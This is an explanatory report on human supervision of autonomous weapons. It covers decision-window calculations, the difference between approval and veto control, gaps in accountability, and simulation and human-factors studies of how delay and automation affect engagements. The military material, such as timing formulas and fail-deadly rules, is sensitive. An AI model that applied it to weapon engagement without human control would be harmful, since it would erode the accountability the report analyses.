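# Speed and Accountability in Human Supervision of Autonomous Weapons: Evidence from Simulations and Human-Factors Studies

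## Human supervision of weapons and what accountability requires

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Human supervision means that a person can approve, watch or stop the attacks it prepares or carries out. A force can raise its operational tempo, the rate at which it completes engagements or decisions, by giving the supervisor less time or removing the supervisor altogether. Either change may make it harder for a person to notice and stop a wrong attack, and for investigators to establish who should answer for it.

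*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes the US Army's Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM), which detects, tracks and engages incoming rounds automatically, with an operator who certifies the target shortly before the gun fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds. In a hypothetical engagement at a base, a commander decided weeks earlier where to put the gun and which mode to run it in. Now the radar picks up a fast object, and the software labels it a rocket. The operator sees the label and a request to authorise fire. This opens the decision window, the time between the machine's recommendation and the last moment when a person can change the outcome. The operator presses the button, and the gun fires.

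Suppose the object was a friendly helicopter. Investigators would collect the radar data, the system's log and the operator's account, and ask what the operator could have seen, whether there was time to refuse, and who chose the settings. Designers, testers and the commander all had chances to prevent the error, most of them long before the helicopter took off, but only the operator could have stopped it during the window for refusal. A former C-RAM operator quoted by DiNapoli said the operator "just presses the button", and that such involvement "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to".

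### Autonomous weapons and software that only nominates targets

Most of the legal argument is about what it means to "select" a target. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group but a model of tank is not, so an operator who releases a weapon against "any tank of this model" has left the selection to the machine. Sari (2026) compares this definition with others, including one from the United Nations talks on these weapons, and all of them share the same core.

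Target-nomination software does not select targets in this sense. It sifts intelligence and proposes targets to people, and it cannot fire. Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel"), which analysts used in Gaza, is the best-known case. At Project Convergence 2020, a US demonstration of new military technology, three systems handled successive steps. TITAN compiled data from many sources, Prometheus recognised threats and generated coordinates, and FIRESTORM paired targets with weapons. DiNapoli, following the Army lawyer Michael Meier, points out that none of the three is a weapon system, so the directive does not govern them. The boundary is odd because a weapon that cues targets to its operator falls under the directive as semi-autonomous, while a separate program that does the same cueing does not. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military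 Academy, likewise distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support tools by whether they select targets without human intervention.

An analyst reviewing a list of buildings proposed as targets and an operator reviewing a rocket proposed as a target both have to judge a machine's recommendation before time runs out, so evidence about one task bears on the other. However, the rocket's flight time limits how long the operator has, whereas the analyst's superiors can often choose how long the analyst has.

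### What happens when the person does nothing

Under approval control, the weapon attacks only if a person authorises the engagement. Under veto control, it attacks unless a person stops it in time. Without supervision, it attacks and nobody can authorise or stop the engagement. Soldiers and officials usually speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but it is more useful to distinguish these arrangements by what the weapon does if nobody intervenes.

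| Mode | Common name | If the person does nothing | What a slow decision costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval control | Human in the loop | No attack | A real threat gets through |
| Veto control | Human on the loop | The attack goes ahead | A wrong attack goes ahead |
| No supervision | Human out of the loop | The attack goes ahead | No decision remains to be slow |

If the C-RAM operator looks away for a few seconds, a real rocket may land on the base under approval control, while under veto control the system may destroy the helicopter. A shorter decision window therefore pressures the operator to approve quickly under approval control. Under veto control, it can end human control without anyone deciding to, because the operator still sits at the console with a working stop button but no longer has time to use it.

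*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out an action if the human approves. At level 6 it informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", and at level 7 it does the whole job and reports afterwards. A weapon under veto control is at level 6 only if the operator has plenty of time to stop it. Without that time, it is at level 7, regardless of how its manual describes it. Human Rights Watch made a similar argument in 2012, when it classed weapons with very limited supervision as out of the loop.

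The labels also depend on which tasks one counts as part of the loop. In DiNapoli's analogy of adaptive cruise control, the driver is in the loop if one defines the system to include steering and switching the device on, and on the loop if the system only manages speed and distance. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that a pilot would direct by "calling plays", and officials disagree about which label fits the pilot. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

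Asking what happens when the person does nothing settles such cases only once the unit of action is defined. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper that Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, uses the individual attack as that unit. On this view, an order from higher command cannot replace judgement about each attack. Roff and Moyes concede that the law does not say in practical terms where one attack ends and the next begins. A weapon that can strike scattered objects of one type would broaden the meaning of "attack" further. The same weapon can also operate in different modes, and the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* uses C-RAM to illustrate how one weapon can fit several official definitions depending on its mode.

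### Who answers for an attack

A chain of accountability is the set of links that investigators can follow from an attack to the people and institutions that must answer for it. In the helicopter case, the designers wrote the classifier and laid out the screen, the commander chose the place and the mode, and the operator authorised the shot. The state fielded the weapon and answers to other states for what its agents do.

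People arguing about such a case use "responsible" in four senses that are easy to confuse. Role responsibility is the set of duties assigned to a person, whether or not that person can affect the result. Causal responsibility is how much the person's decisions shape the outcome, which researchers have tried to quantify. Moral responsibility is the blame a person deserves, given what they knew and could have done. Legal responsibility is what a court or another state can hold against a person or a government under an existing rule.

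In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Navy investigators blamed the crew, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. DiNapoli quotes press reporting that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology had faced any known consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this tendency to blame the operator of a human-machine system a "moral crumple zone". A weapon supervisor with very little time to intervene is badly exposed to such blame, because they have the same duty but less influence over the outcome.

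The law alone does not close this gap. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) distinguishes state responsibility from individual criminal responsibility for war crimes. A state is responsible for any breach of its international obligations that its agents commit, although lawyers dispute when an unintended incident amounts to a breach. Criminal responsibility is narrower and applies to individuals who intend to attack protected people or objects, or who know that the weapon will cause excessive civilian harm. Whether recklessness is enough remains unsettled.

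An operator who accepts a wrong label in a few seconds will often have lacked the intent and knowledge needed for criminal liability. The commander may have lacked them too, and Bo and colleagues find it unclear when a developer's work would amount to taking part in a crime. A state could then be responsible for an attack for which no individual is criminally liable. Roff and Moyes note that commanders are liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes only where they had "effective control" over those subordinates.

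### Oversight integrity and meaningful human control

Oversight integrity is the degree to which a supervisor's decision meets three testable conditions: it is informed, it can change the outcome, and it can be reconstructed afterwards.

- **Understanding.** The supervisor knows enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to tell a right recommendation from a wrong one. Researchers can plant wrong recommendations and count how many the supervisor catches.
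- **Power to change the outcome.** A different decision would have led to a different result. The test compares the decision window with the supervisor's response latency, the time from seeing a recommendation to acting on it, plus whatever time the weapon needs to obey.
- **A usable record.** Someone who was not there can work out what the supervisor saw, did and had reason to believe. An independent reviewer can attempt this from the logs alone.

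A supervisor can have power over a weapon, an understanding of the situation, or a record of the decision without having the other two. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation's remark that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and yet, by "only reflexively pressing a button", exercise little judgement. That operator has power but lacks understanding. The C-RAM operator who recognises the helicopter just after the last round has left the barrel understands the situation but can no longer change the outcome. A log can record an approval to the millisecond even if the operator gave it without any judgement. Bo and colleagues expect digital logs to help investigators trace conduct to particular people, but warn that opaque AI makes it harder to collect and assess evidence about an incident.

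Diplomats discuss much of this under the name "meaningful human control", a phrase Article 36 brought to a UN expert meeting in 2014. According to Roff and Moyes, the idea rests on two premises: that a machine applying force with no human control is broadly unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without awareness, is not exercising that control. Many people accept both premises but disagree about what control would be enough.

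The sharpest disagreement is over whether people must be able to stop an attack. DiNapoli compares four proposed definitions of meaningful control, and only one does not require a way to intervene. That definition, proposed in 2015 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge lawfulness, and proper testing and training. By contrast, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts, asked in 2014 for full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly. DiNapoli also leaves out intervention, proposing that control is generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape a system's outcomes, partly because at least 30 nations already use autonomous or semi-autonomous defences. Such wide use is a reason to think that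 requiring intervention would be burdensome, but a weaker reason to think that control without it is meaningful.

Even definitions that require intervention may require less than they seem to. Roff and Moyes allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they allow another system to intervene. An automatic cut-off could therefore satisfy their wording without any human judgement at the time of intervention.

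Governments have not agreed on what human supervision of weapons requires. The UN talks now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records their chair asking whether people can exercise it before the weapon selects a target. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) proposes replacing "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" with "mindful", on the grounds that "meaningful" is too vague and contentious. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is possible only where there is meaningful human control. That is partly a claim about evidence, because it implies that if people lose control during the time available to intervene, no one can be held accountable afterwards.

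### The trade-off as a question for evidence

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a Washington hearing where critics gave that warning. Checking such a warning requires finding out which parts of oversight integrity suffer when people have less time to decide, and by how much.

There is no reason to expect the supervisor's power to change the outcome, the supervisor's understanding, and the record to fail together. The supervisor should lose that power suddenly, when the window becomes shorter than the supervisor's latency plus the weapon's own delay. Understanding probably declines more gradually, as the supervisor makes fewer and fewer checks. The record might be complete and still be of little use to an inquiry, because it can't contain the reasons for a decision if the supervisor had no time to weigh any. These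 are guesses based on the definitions, and data could overturn them.

Most of the data come from simulations and human-factors studies. A simulation is a program that plays out engagements under stated rules. In an agent-based model, for example, many units each follow their own rules, and their interactions produce the overall result. The analyst can cut the human delay from ten seconds to two, run the battle thousands of times and count the losses, even for battles that nobody could stage. The results show what follows from the model's assumptions. But these programs often represent the human supervisor only as a delay and an error rate that the modeller chose, and such programs cannot show how judgement changes when time runs short.

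Human-factors experiments can show whether time pressure affects how well people catch a machine's errors. Researchers randomly vary the time limit and measure who catches the planted errors, so they can attribute a difference in accuracy to the time limit itself. They learn much less about battles, because the participants are often volunteers at a screen, nobody dies if they are wrong, and the machine's mistakes may be far more frequent than they would be in service. A simulation that borrows its delays and error rates from experiments can account for both tempo and human judgement, while one that assumes a perfect human judge measures only the effect of delay. With either method, researchers can test whether the logs are adequate for accountability only if they also give them to an outsider and ask what happened.

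## The time budget of a weapon engagement

A weapon engagement has six stages: sensing, classification, transmission, human decision, launch and flight. Under human supervision, a person decides in only one of them. In sensing, a radar or camera gathers enough data to report an object. Classification software then labels the object and estimates where it is going. Transmission carries the label to the supervisor and, after the human decision, carries the supervisor's command to the weapon. Launch is the delay between the command and the weapon's departure, and flight is the time the weapon needs to reach its target. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress et al., 2020) divides the sequence further and lists 17 steps that call for a decision, from collecting data to authorising a second attack.

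### Working out the decision window

The calculation runs backwards from the last moment at which a hit would still do any good. Subtracting the weapon's flight time from that moment gives the latest useful launch. The supervisor gets whatever the machines leave of the time before it:

**Decision window = time from detection to latest useful launch − machine and transmission time**

For a missile flying straight at the defended position, this becomes

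W = (D − I)/v − I/u − m

Here D is the missile's distance at detection, I is the distance at which the interceptor must hit it, v is the missile's speed and u is the interceptor's. The last term, m, covers all the machine work, including transmission and the launch delay.

In a hypothetical engagement, a radar detects a missile at 24 km, the defenders must hit it at least 3 km away, their interceptor flies at 900 m/s, and the machines need 10 seconds.

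| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flies from 24 km to 3 km | 70 s | 23.3 s |
| Interceptor flies 3 km | 3.3 s | 3.3 s |
| Latest useful launch, after detection | 66.7 s | 20 s |
| Machine processing | 10 s | 10 s |
| **Left for the person** | **about 57 s** | **10 s** |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the person's time by more than four-fifths, because the interceptor and the machines still need 13.3 seconds. At about 1,575 m/s, the person has no time left. Against the 900 m/s missile, halving the machine time would give the person 15 seconds, while doubling the radar's range would give about 37, so a better radar would help supervision more than faster software.

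The window is an upper limit, and an operator who uses all of it loses the chance of a second shot. Against the 900 m/s missile, taking more than about three seconds to approve rules out a second shot, even if checking the first result and relaunching took no time. Against the slower missile, the operator could take about 52 seconds to decide and still have time for another launch.

Under veto control, the time a person has to refuse also depends on when the software chooses to fire. If the weapon fires as soon as it has classified the slower missile, the person has no time to refuse before launch, although the geometry allowed 57 seconds. A designer could program the weapon to wait, but it would then fire later and take fewer shots.

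Whether an operator can still intervene after launch depends on the weapon. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, recounts a strike in Serbia in April 1999, during the US air campaign over Kosovo. An F-15E crew fired a remotely steered weapon at the reported position of a mobile radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the weapon's nose became clear, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. A crew cannot redirect a fire-and-forget missile this way after launch. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* gives the example of a missile that homes in on a radar, which may be on top of a school or hospital.

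The supervisor also needs time to understand the recommendation. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, model a person and a machine as two decision loops that may run at very different speeds. In their hypothetical air-traffic example, software proposes a new landing order, but the controller gets no benefit from it if it is incomprehensible, takes too long to work through, or keeps changing. The paper has no measurements, but the same failures would reduce a weapon supervisor's usable time without changing any term in the formula.

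### Published engagement times

Official figures tend to cover a whole engagement, and the human operator has only part of that time. In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that US Patriot air-defence batteries were protecting. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said at a Pentagon briefing that the crew expected "approximately two minutes, 120 seconds, to either succeed or fail". That time also had to cover the radar's work and the interceptors' flight, so the lieutenant who controlled the missiles had less than two minutes to act.

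Jones and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School estimated timelines by dividing published detection ranges by missile speeds. A Chinese WZ-8 drone that an early-warning radar detects at 4,828 km leaves 58.65 minutes before impact. A DF-17 hypersonic missile that a ship's radar detects at 310 km leaves 1.51 minutes. They report 9.72 minutes for their middle case, a DF-21D missile, although the ranges and speeds they list would give about 23. They dropped two Army radars with ranges of 10 and 20 km because the timelines were well under a minute.

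They then divided the time equally among the 17 steps in the longest and shortest cases, which gives about three and a half minutes a step against the drone and about five seconds a step against the DF-17. These are allotments, and nobody timed a person making the decisions, which also weakens the team's simulated engagements. The team warns that when one step runs long, the others must go faster or the defence fails, and this warning does not depend on the allotted times.

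Even the 1.51 minutes overstates the time available. The delays the team assumed outside the 17 steps (a quarter of a second per network message, one second to fire) total about six seconds, too little to include much of an interceptor's flight. If the defenders must hit the DF-17 at 30 km with an interceptor as fast as the Navy's SM-2, which the team lists at about 1,200 m/s, the interceptor needs 25 seconds to get there. Only about 57 of the original 90 seconds then remain for all the machine and human steps together.

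Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also gave a figure of 90 seconds, but for a different interval. According to The Cipher Brief, he told senators in 2026 that a space-based interceptor in Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, "before it separates into decoys and multiple munitions". This interval begins at the enemy's launch and ends long before impact. Planners who choose to intercept that early accept a short window because the target is simpler.

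### What faster approval does for tempo

Meeting a deadline and completing more engagements per hour are separate gains. The gain in engagements per hour depends on the share of the whole cycle taken up by human tasks. If each engagement must finish before the next begins, cutting s seconds from a cycle of T seconds multiplies the engagement rate by T/(T − s).

Cutting approval from 10 seconds to 2 raises the engagement rate by 7% in a 120-second cycle (120/112) and more than doubles it in a 15-second cycle (15/7). Abolishing approval altogether would raise the rate by 9% in the long cycle and triple it in the short one. If engagements overlap, the slowest stage limits the rate instead of the total cycle time, and targets may queue for a busy supervisor.

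The short cycle may be the long one after engineers have automated everything except approval. If a force cuts the other 110 seconds to 5, the whole cycle becomes eight times faster, but the ten-second approval grows from 8% of the cycle to two-thirds of it. The supervisor therefore looks slow, even though approval takes no longer than before.

Missile defence has a short engagement cycle and a hard deadline, so the seconds a human takes can determine how many missiles the defenders engage and whether they hit any.

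Strikes on fleeing targets also have a deadline, but it is often looser. For example, a vehicle driving at 15 m/s towards a tunnel 3 km away will be out of reach in 200 seconds. If an armed drone overhead needs 15 seconds for processing and 25 for its missile's flight, the supervisor has 160 seconds to decide. Approving in 2 seconds instead of 10 makes no difference to whether the missile arrives in time. If the drone must first fly for three minutes to get within range, the vehicle escapes even with instant approval because the drone started too far away.

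In a **planned strike**, final approval usually takes a tiny share of the total time. If preparation takes 24 hours, including a ten-minute review, removing the review raises the rate of strikes by 0.7%. People spend more of the time finding and analysing targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, cites reports from the 2026 Iran war that automated targeting allowed a volume of strikes that human-only targeting could not have sustained. Automation can produce such gains by replacing hours of human analysis, without cutting the time for the final decision, but it also increases the number of proposed targets that the person approving strikes must consider.

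### Is human approval too slow?

Michael's case for autonomy starts with defense against a hypersonic missile. He argued, as SecurityWeek reported in March 2026, that a human operator with 90 seconds to respond "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what the interceptor is attacking. He considered an autonomous response low-risk because it would happen in space, against an object that was already attacking. Time is only part of this argument. If the operator can't tell a warhead from a decoy, more time will help only if it brings better information. Michael also spoke of different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk, so his missile example doesn't justify removing human approval everywhere.

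Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the first US directive on autonomous weapons, distinguishes three roles a person may have in an engagement. The essential operator makes the weapon work, for example by steering it. The moral agent judges whether the attack is justified, and the fail-safe stops the attack if something goes wrong. The F-15E crew did all three. Homing weapons have largely taken over the steering, which leaves the person to authorise targets. Scharre argues that for many applications a force could keep human authorisation "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay".

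His clearest example is defence against people on foot. Attackers running at 4 m/s cover 40 metres during a ten-second approval, while a missile at 900 m/s covers 9 km. Scharre accepts that salvos of rockets and missiles can overwhelm human operators, and says that faster enemy weapons could create more such situations. He and Michael therefore hold similar views on missile defence, but they would disagree if someone used the missile case to justify removing approval from slower engagements.

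Scharre bases the claim about "many applications" on how weapons work and doesn't count them, so it needs checking against each weapon's own window and cycle. With C-RAM, an operator can give approval even within a rocket's short flight. The software marks out sectors around friendly aircraft where the gun must not fire, and the operator makes a final check. Approval can be quick because the software does most of the protective work before the operator is involved, but for the same reason the approval may involve little independent judgement.

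Approval also limits the damage from a fault, a benefit that a calculation of tempo leaves out. Scharre compares the approving operator to a circuit breaker in a financial market, because each engagement needs a fresh decision and one fault can't continue through a series of engagements. Under veto control, the damage depends on how soon the supervisor notices and stops the fault. If a faulty weapon attacks every 5 seconds and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to recognise the fault and stop it, about four wrong attacks will go ahead, or about eight at twice the rate of fire.

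Some forces handle the conflict by switching modes. The operator of a Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, can turn on automatic engagement when too many missiles approach. In *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) recommend the same principle, with people weighing the options when there is time and engagements becoming more automatic when there is very little. This preserves human approval when there is time for it, but somebody must recognise early enough that a switch is needed, and must remember to switch back.

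### Jamming and lost links

All these calculations assume that messages arrive without delay. A degraded link shortens the window because information reaches the supervisor late and the supervisor's command reaches the weapon late. With a two-second delay each way, the supervisor facing the 900 m/s missile has six seconds instead of ten.

When the link fails completely, a weapon under approval control receives no authorisation and holds its fire, so an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the link. Under veto control, the weapon receives no refusal and continues its attacks without human supervision. A designer can prevent this by making the weapon stop whenever it loses contact, but then jamming can stop that weapon from firing too.

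Scharre describes three sets of rules that a military could give an uncrewed vehicle for the time after it loses contact:

| Rule | Targets a person has already authorised | Threats to the vehicle itself | New targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Attacks | Non-lethal defence only | No attack |
| Fail-dangerous | Attacks | Limited lethal force | No attack |
| Fail-deadly | Attacks | Lethal force | Attacks |

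Even the fail-safe rule lets authorised attacks proceed. If a church appears where the radar should be, nobody can call off the attack, not even the person who approved the target.

Americans for Responsible Innovation calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a vehicle that loses contact with its operator may be useless without it. The group also considers the risk of unintended attacks highest in this situation, since no human fail-safe remains. Scharre doubts that the argument extends to offensive weapons that choose new targets. Jam-resistant radios still work over short distances at low data rates, so a crew in a nearby vehicle could approve targets for uncrewed vehicles further forward. That keeps a person in control but puts the crew closer to the fighting, and the low data rate limits how much of the scene they can see before they approve a target.

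Under the U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive, if communications were degraded or lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 text has no such clause, but it has a broader rule that a weapon unable to complete an engagement within the intended time and area must stop or obtain further operator input. The change may matter little for semi-autonomous weapons, because one that picked new targets after losing contact would no longer meet the department's definition of semi-autonomous.

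The communications link matters more for weapons under veto control. Older defences of this kind sit on crewed ships and bases, where cables connect the operators to the weapon and somebody can walk over and disable it. Scharre (2023) points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the new directive no longer requires people to be beside such weapons, and that the military may now put them on uncrewed vessels without special senior approval. A supervisor on shore can stop such a weapon only while the link is working.

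## What combat simulations show about shortening or removing human approval

A time budget shows how many seconds human approval takes in an engagement, and a simulation can show how those seconds affect the result. The US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tried this in the System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU) programme, which simulated a future company of 200 to 300 soldiers with large numbers of drones and ground robots. Real soldiers commanded the simulated robots, which could organise themselves, recognise targets and deal with them unaided.

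The public account of SESU is a conference report without published figures, by the defence news site Breaking Defense, which was allowed to cover the event only if it named no speakers. An expert on the programme said that when the AI controlled the swarms, "the humans constantly want to interrupt them". The expert said that sending a person a picture of the target and waiting for them to look at it and press the button took "an eternity at machine speed", and that an army that slowed its AI to human speed would lose. Another objection to human control was that people who direct every step limit the machine to tactics they could have thought of themselves. An Army researcher whose team had run hundreds of thousands of virtual fights advised against expecting the AI to behave like a human.

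Soldiers evidently interrupted often, but the report doesn't give the share of interruptions that were justified. An interruption counts as delay whether it saves a friendly patrol or spoils a good shot. Telling the two apart would require checking what the machine was about to attack each time. The setting also favoured the machine. According to Breaking Defense, AI could manage such swarms only in the "radically simplified environment" of a simulation. The fewer mistakes the machine makes there, the less useful interruptions appear.

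### What a delay costs in a dogfight and a drone strike

*The Effects of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Command and Control Latency* (Thirtyacre, 2021) measured the harm done by delay more carefully, though the delay was in the communications link. Thirtyacre put 29 active-duty fighter pilots in a virtual-reality simulator and analysed the results of 28. Each pilot fought a computer-controlled opponent 12 times at close range. Software delayed the response to the pilot's controls by zero to 1.25 seconds, as a satellite link to a distant aircraft might. Half the fights began head-on at 450 knots, and the other half side by side at 250 knots.

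Thirtyacre scored each fight by position. A pilot directly behind the opponent and pointing at it gets 1, and a pilot directly in front of the opponent gets −1. The average scores were:

| Delay (seconds) | High-speed fights | Low-speed fights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.539 | 0.659 |
| 0.25 | 0.491 | 0.616 |
| 0.50 | 0.387 | 0.568 |
| 0.75 | 0.314 | 0.453 |
| 1.00 | 0.342 | 0.308 |
| 1.25 | 0.133 | 0.189 |

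These scores are not success rates, so 0.539 doesn't mean that pilots won 54% of their fights. The drop in score is more useful than the scores themselves, because Thirtyacre deliberately gave the pilots a better aircraft than their opponent's. They pulled turns of up to 11 g, while the opponent never exceeded 7.3 g, so a positive score at 1.25 seconds doesn't mean that a pilot with that delay would usually come out ahead. Between equal aircraft, Thirtyacre expects a delay of 1.25 seconds to lower a pilot's score in a high-speed fight from about zero to about −0.4, which would probably mean losing.

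The delays harmed performance unevenly. A quarter-second delay made no statistically significant difference at either speed. In the high-speed fights, scores hardly changed between delays of half a second and one second, perhaps because pilots could hold a steady turn and needed fewer corrections. In preliminary trials with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots struggled to control the aircraft and several flew into the ground, so Thirtyacre capped the delay at 1.25 seconds.

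Dougherty, Hill and Moore (2002), in *Modeling Signal Latency Effects Using Arena*, simulated a slower task, in which a drone films a moving vehicle and sends the pictures by satellite to an operator. The operator marks the vehicle, and the drone then points a laser at the marked spot to guide a bomb. The modellers drew the delay for the pictures at random from bands ranging from less than a thousandth of a second to 10–50 seconds, with a tenth of that for the returning command. They also varied the vehicle's speed from 10 to 50 feet per second and measured how far the laser spot was from the vehicle.

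The miss distance grew in proportion to both delay and speed, as expected, since a vehicle moving at 50 feet per second travels 150 feet in three seconds. With almost no delay, the miss was under a foot. Letting the vehicle turn at random did not change the average miss, but Dougherty and colleagues suspected this was an artefact, because random turns may cancel out. A driver trying to avoid a bomb might increase the miss distance.

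Both studies provide evidence about one half of the trade-off, the military disadvantage of acting late. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, Thirtyacre also argues that signal delay affects a fight much as slow human decisions do, and that the two delays add together. This is true to the extent that the target keeps moving during either delay, but a communication delay only partly represents human deliberation.

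In the dogfight, the delay affected every control movement. Pilots rolled past the angle they wanted, corrected, and overshot again because the correction also arrived late. Approving a launch delays the engagement only once, and a homing missile then steers itself with no human delay. An extra second might therefore ruin a pilot's aim but make almost no difference to a supervisor who has a minute to decide.

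Unlike signal delay, deliberation can also improve the decision. The F-15E crew over Serbia used the last seconds before impact to recognise a church. If the link had delayed their picture by those seconds, they would have seen the church too late to act. A supervisor can also spend two seconds on an obvious case and twenty on a doubtful one, whereas a slow link delays every case equally. A latency study therefore measures the harm done by delay, but not how much a person could have improved the decision in that time.

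### Decision time inside a simulated air-defence team

*Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) uses an agent-based model to simulate the behaviour of the 11-person team that runs air defence for a group of warships from an Aegis cruiser, a ship with a powerful radar and missile system. Some agents detect and report aircraft, others classify them, and others carry out orders. They pass messages to one another and work through queues, so one slow or mistaken agent can delay or mislead the rest.

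An agent classifies an aircraft by adding up weighted points for its course, speed, altitude, radio signals, origin and identification code, then comparing the total with thresholds that depend on the threat level the user has set. It classifies an aircraft with 470 points as neutral at the lowest threat level, suspect at the middle one and hostile at the highest. Someone reconstructing a wrong classification would therefore need to know who set the threat level, as well as what the officer at the console did.

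The model includes decision time explicitly. A "cautious" agent takes up to 30 seconds to decide, a "balanced" one up to 20 and an "aggressive" one up to 10, with the time drawn uniformly from the range. The user can also switch on a rule that makes the ship fire automatically at any close, fast missile that meets conditions people set beforehand. The model therefore has nearly everything needed for an experiment on shortening or removing human approval.

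In a different experiment, Calfee and Rowe varied skill, experience, fatigue and the state of the radar over 170 runs, usually with balanced decision-makers. They did not allow the team to take defensive measures, so it could misclassify an aircraft but could not shoot one down by mistake. The runs therefore measured the rate of human error but not the rate of wrong attacks. Calfee and Rowe also give no figures for how the 10-, 20- and 30-second limits affected errors. Nine air-defence experts rated the realism of various effects on a scale of 1 to 7, and the effect of changing the senior officer's decision style got the lowest mark, 4.33.

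The runs suggest that speed is a poor guide to accuracy. Moving the senior tactical officer from one extreme of fatigue to the other changed the time per task by 4% and the error rate by 67%. Varying the officer's skill in the same way changed them by 2% and 63%. An investigator with only the officer's response times would have trouble telling a rested officer from an exhausted one. The sizes of these effects depend on success probabilities that the modellers set after interviewing five experts, so they reflect informed opinion rather than measurements of real officers.

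In another comparison, Calfee and Rowe paired an exhausted expert commander with a rested team of novices, and a rested novice commander with an exhausted team of experts. The first combination did better on everything except initial radar detection, and they concluded that the team's condition matters more than the commander's. But the rested team was also the less skilled one, so the result could equally mean that rest matters more than experience in this model.

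The program keeps separate logs of events, each agent's decisions and equipment faults. A user can compare what the team believed about an aircraft with the truth, which few real inquiries can do. The program would be a good setting for testing whether a record is usable, but Calfee and Rowe intended the logs for training.

### Who does the work when the machine speeds up

A study from the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, addresses the trade-off more directly than any of these, because it measured both team performance and human involvement as the machine's pace changed. Participants played a tablet game called Space Navigator. A spaceship appears every two seconds, and the player draws a line with a finger to send it to the planet of the same colour. Players earn points for arrivals and bonuses, and lose points for collisions and time in no-fly zones.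 If the player leaves a ship untouched for a set time, a software agent draws a straight line to its planet, ignoring anything in the way.

*Timing Within Human-Agent Interaction and its Effects on Team Performance* first describes an experiment with 36 volunteers in which the agent waited two seconds. The volunteers handed over most of the work, although Goodman, Miller and colleagues had expected them to keep drawing routes and leave the agent only what they couldn't get to. The average score rose from about 5,800 to 8,040, or 39%, while the number of routes that people started in a five-minute game fell from 126 to 23. The number of existing routes they redrew doubled, from 22 to 44, so they had largely switched from playing to supervising.

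The reason was probably that nobody could keep up alone for long. A new ship arrived every two seconds, but a person needed 2.6 seconds on average to deal with each one.

The team then built a simulation of the player, the agent and the game to predict the effects of other delays. Its central part was the probability that the player would leave a ship to the agent. This probability depended on the number of ships on the screen, according to a curve fitted to the first experiment, and fell by about 0.106 for each extra second that the agent waited. The 0.106 figure came from a straight line between two assumed points: people could hardly ever act before an agent with a 0.1-second delay, and would hardly ever wait for one with an 11.6-second delay. With a two-second delay, the model's results closely matched the first experiment, but this was a weak test because the team had built the model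 from the same data.

*Understanding Effects of Autonomous Agent Timing on Human-Agent Teams* (Goodman, 2016) reports a later, better test in which 20 new volunteers each played 15 five-minute games, three at each of five delays.

| Agent's delay | Who drew the first route | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | The agent, every time | Highest |
| 2.6 s | The agent, for 86% of ships | Not significantly below the highest |
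| 5.6 s | People, slightly more often than the agent | Significantly lower |
| 8.6 s | People, almost every time | About 2,100 points below the highest |
| 11.6 s | People, almost every time | About the same as at 8.6 s |

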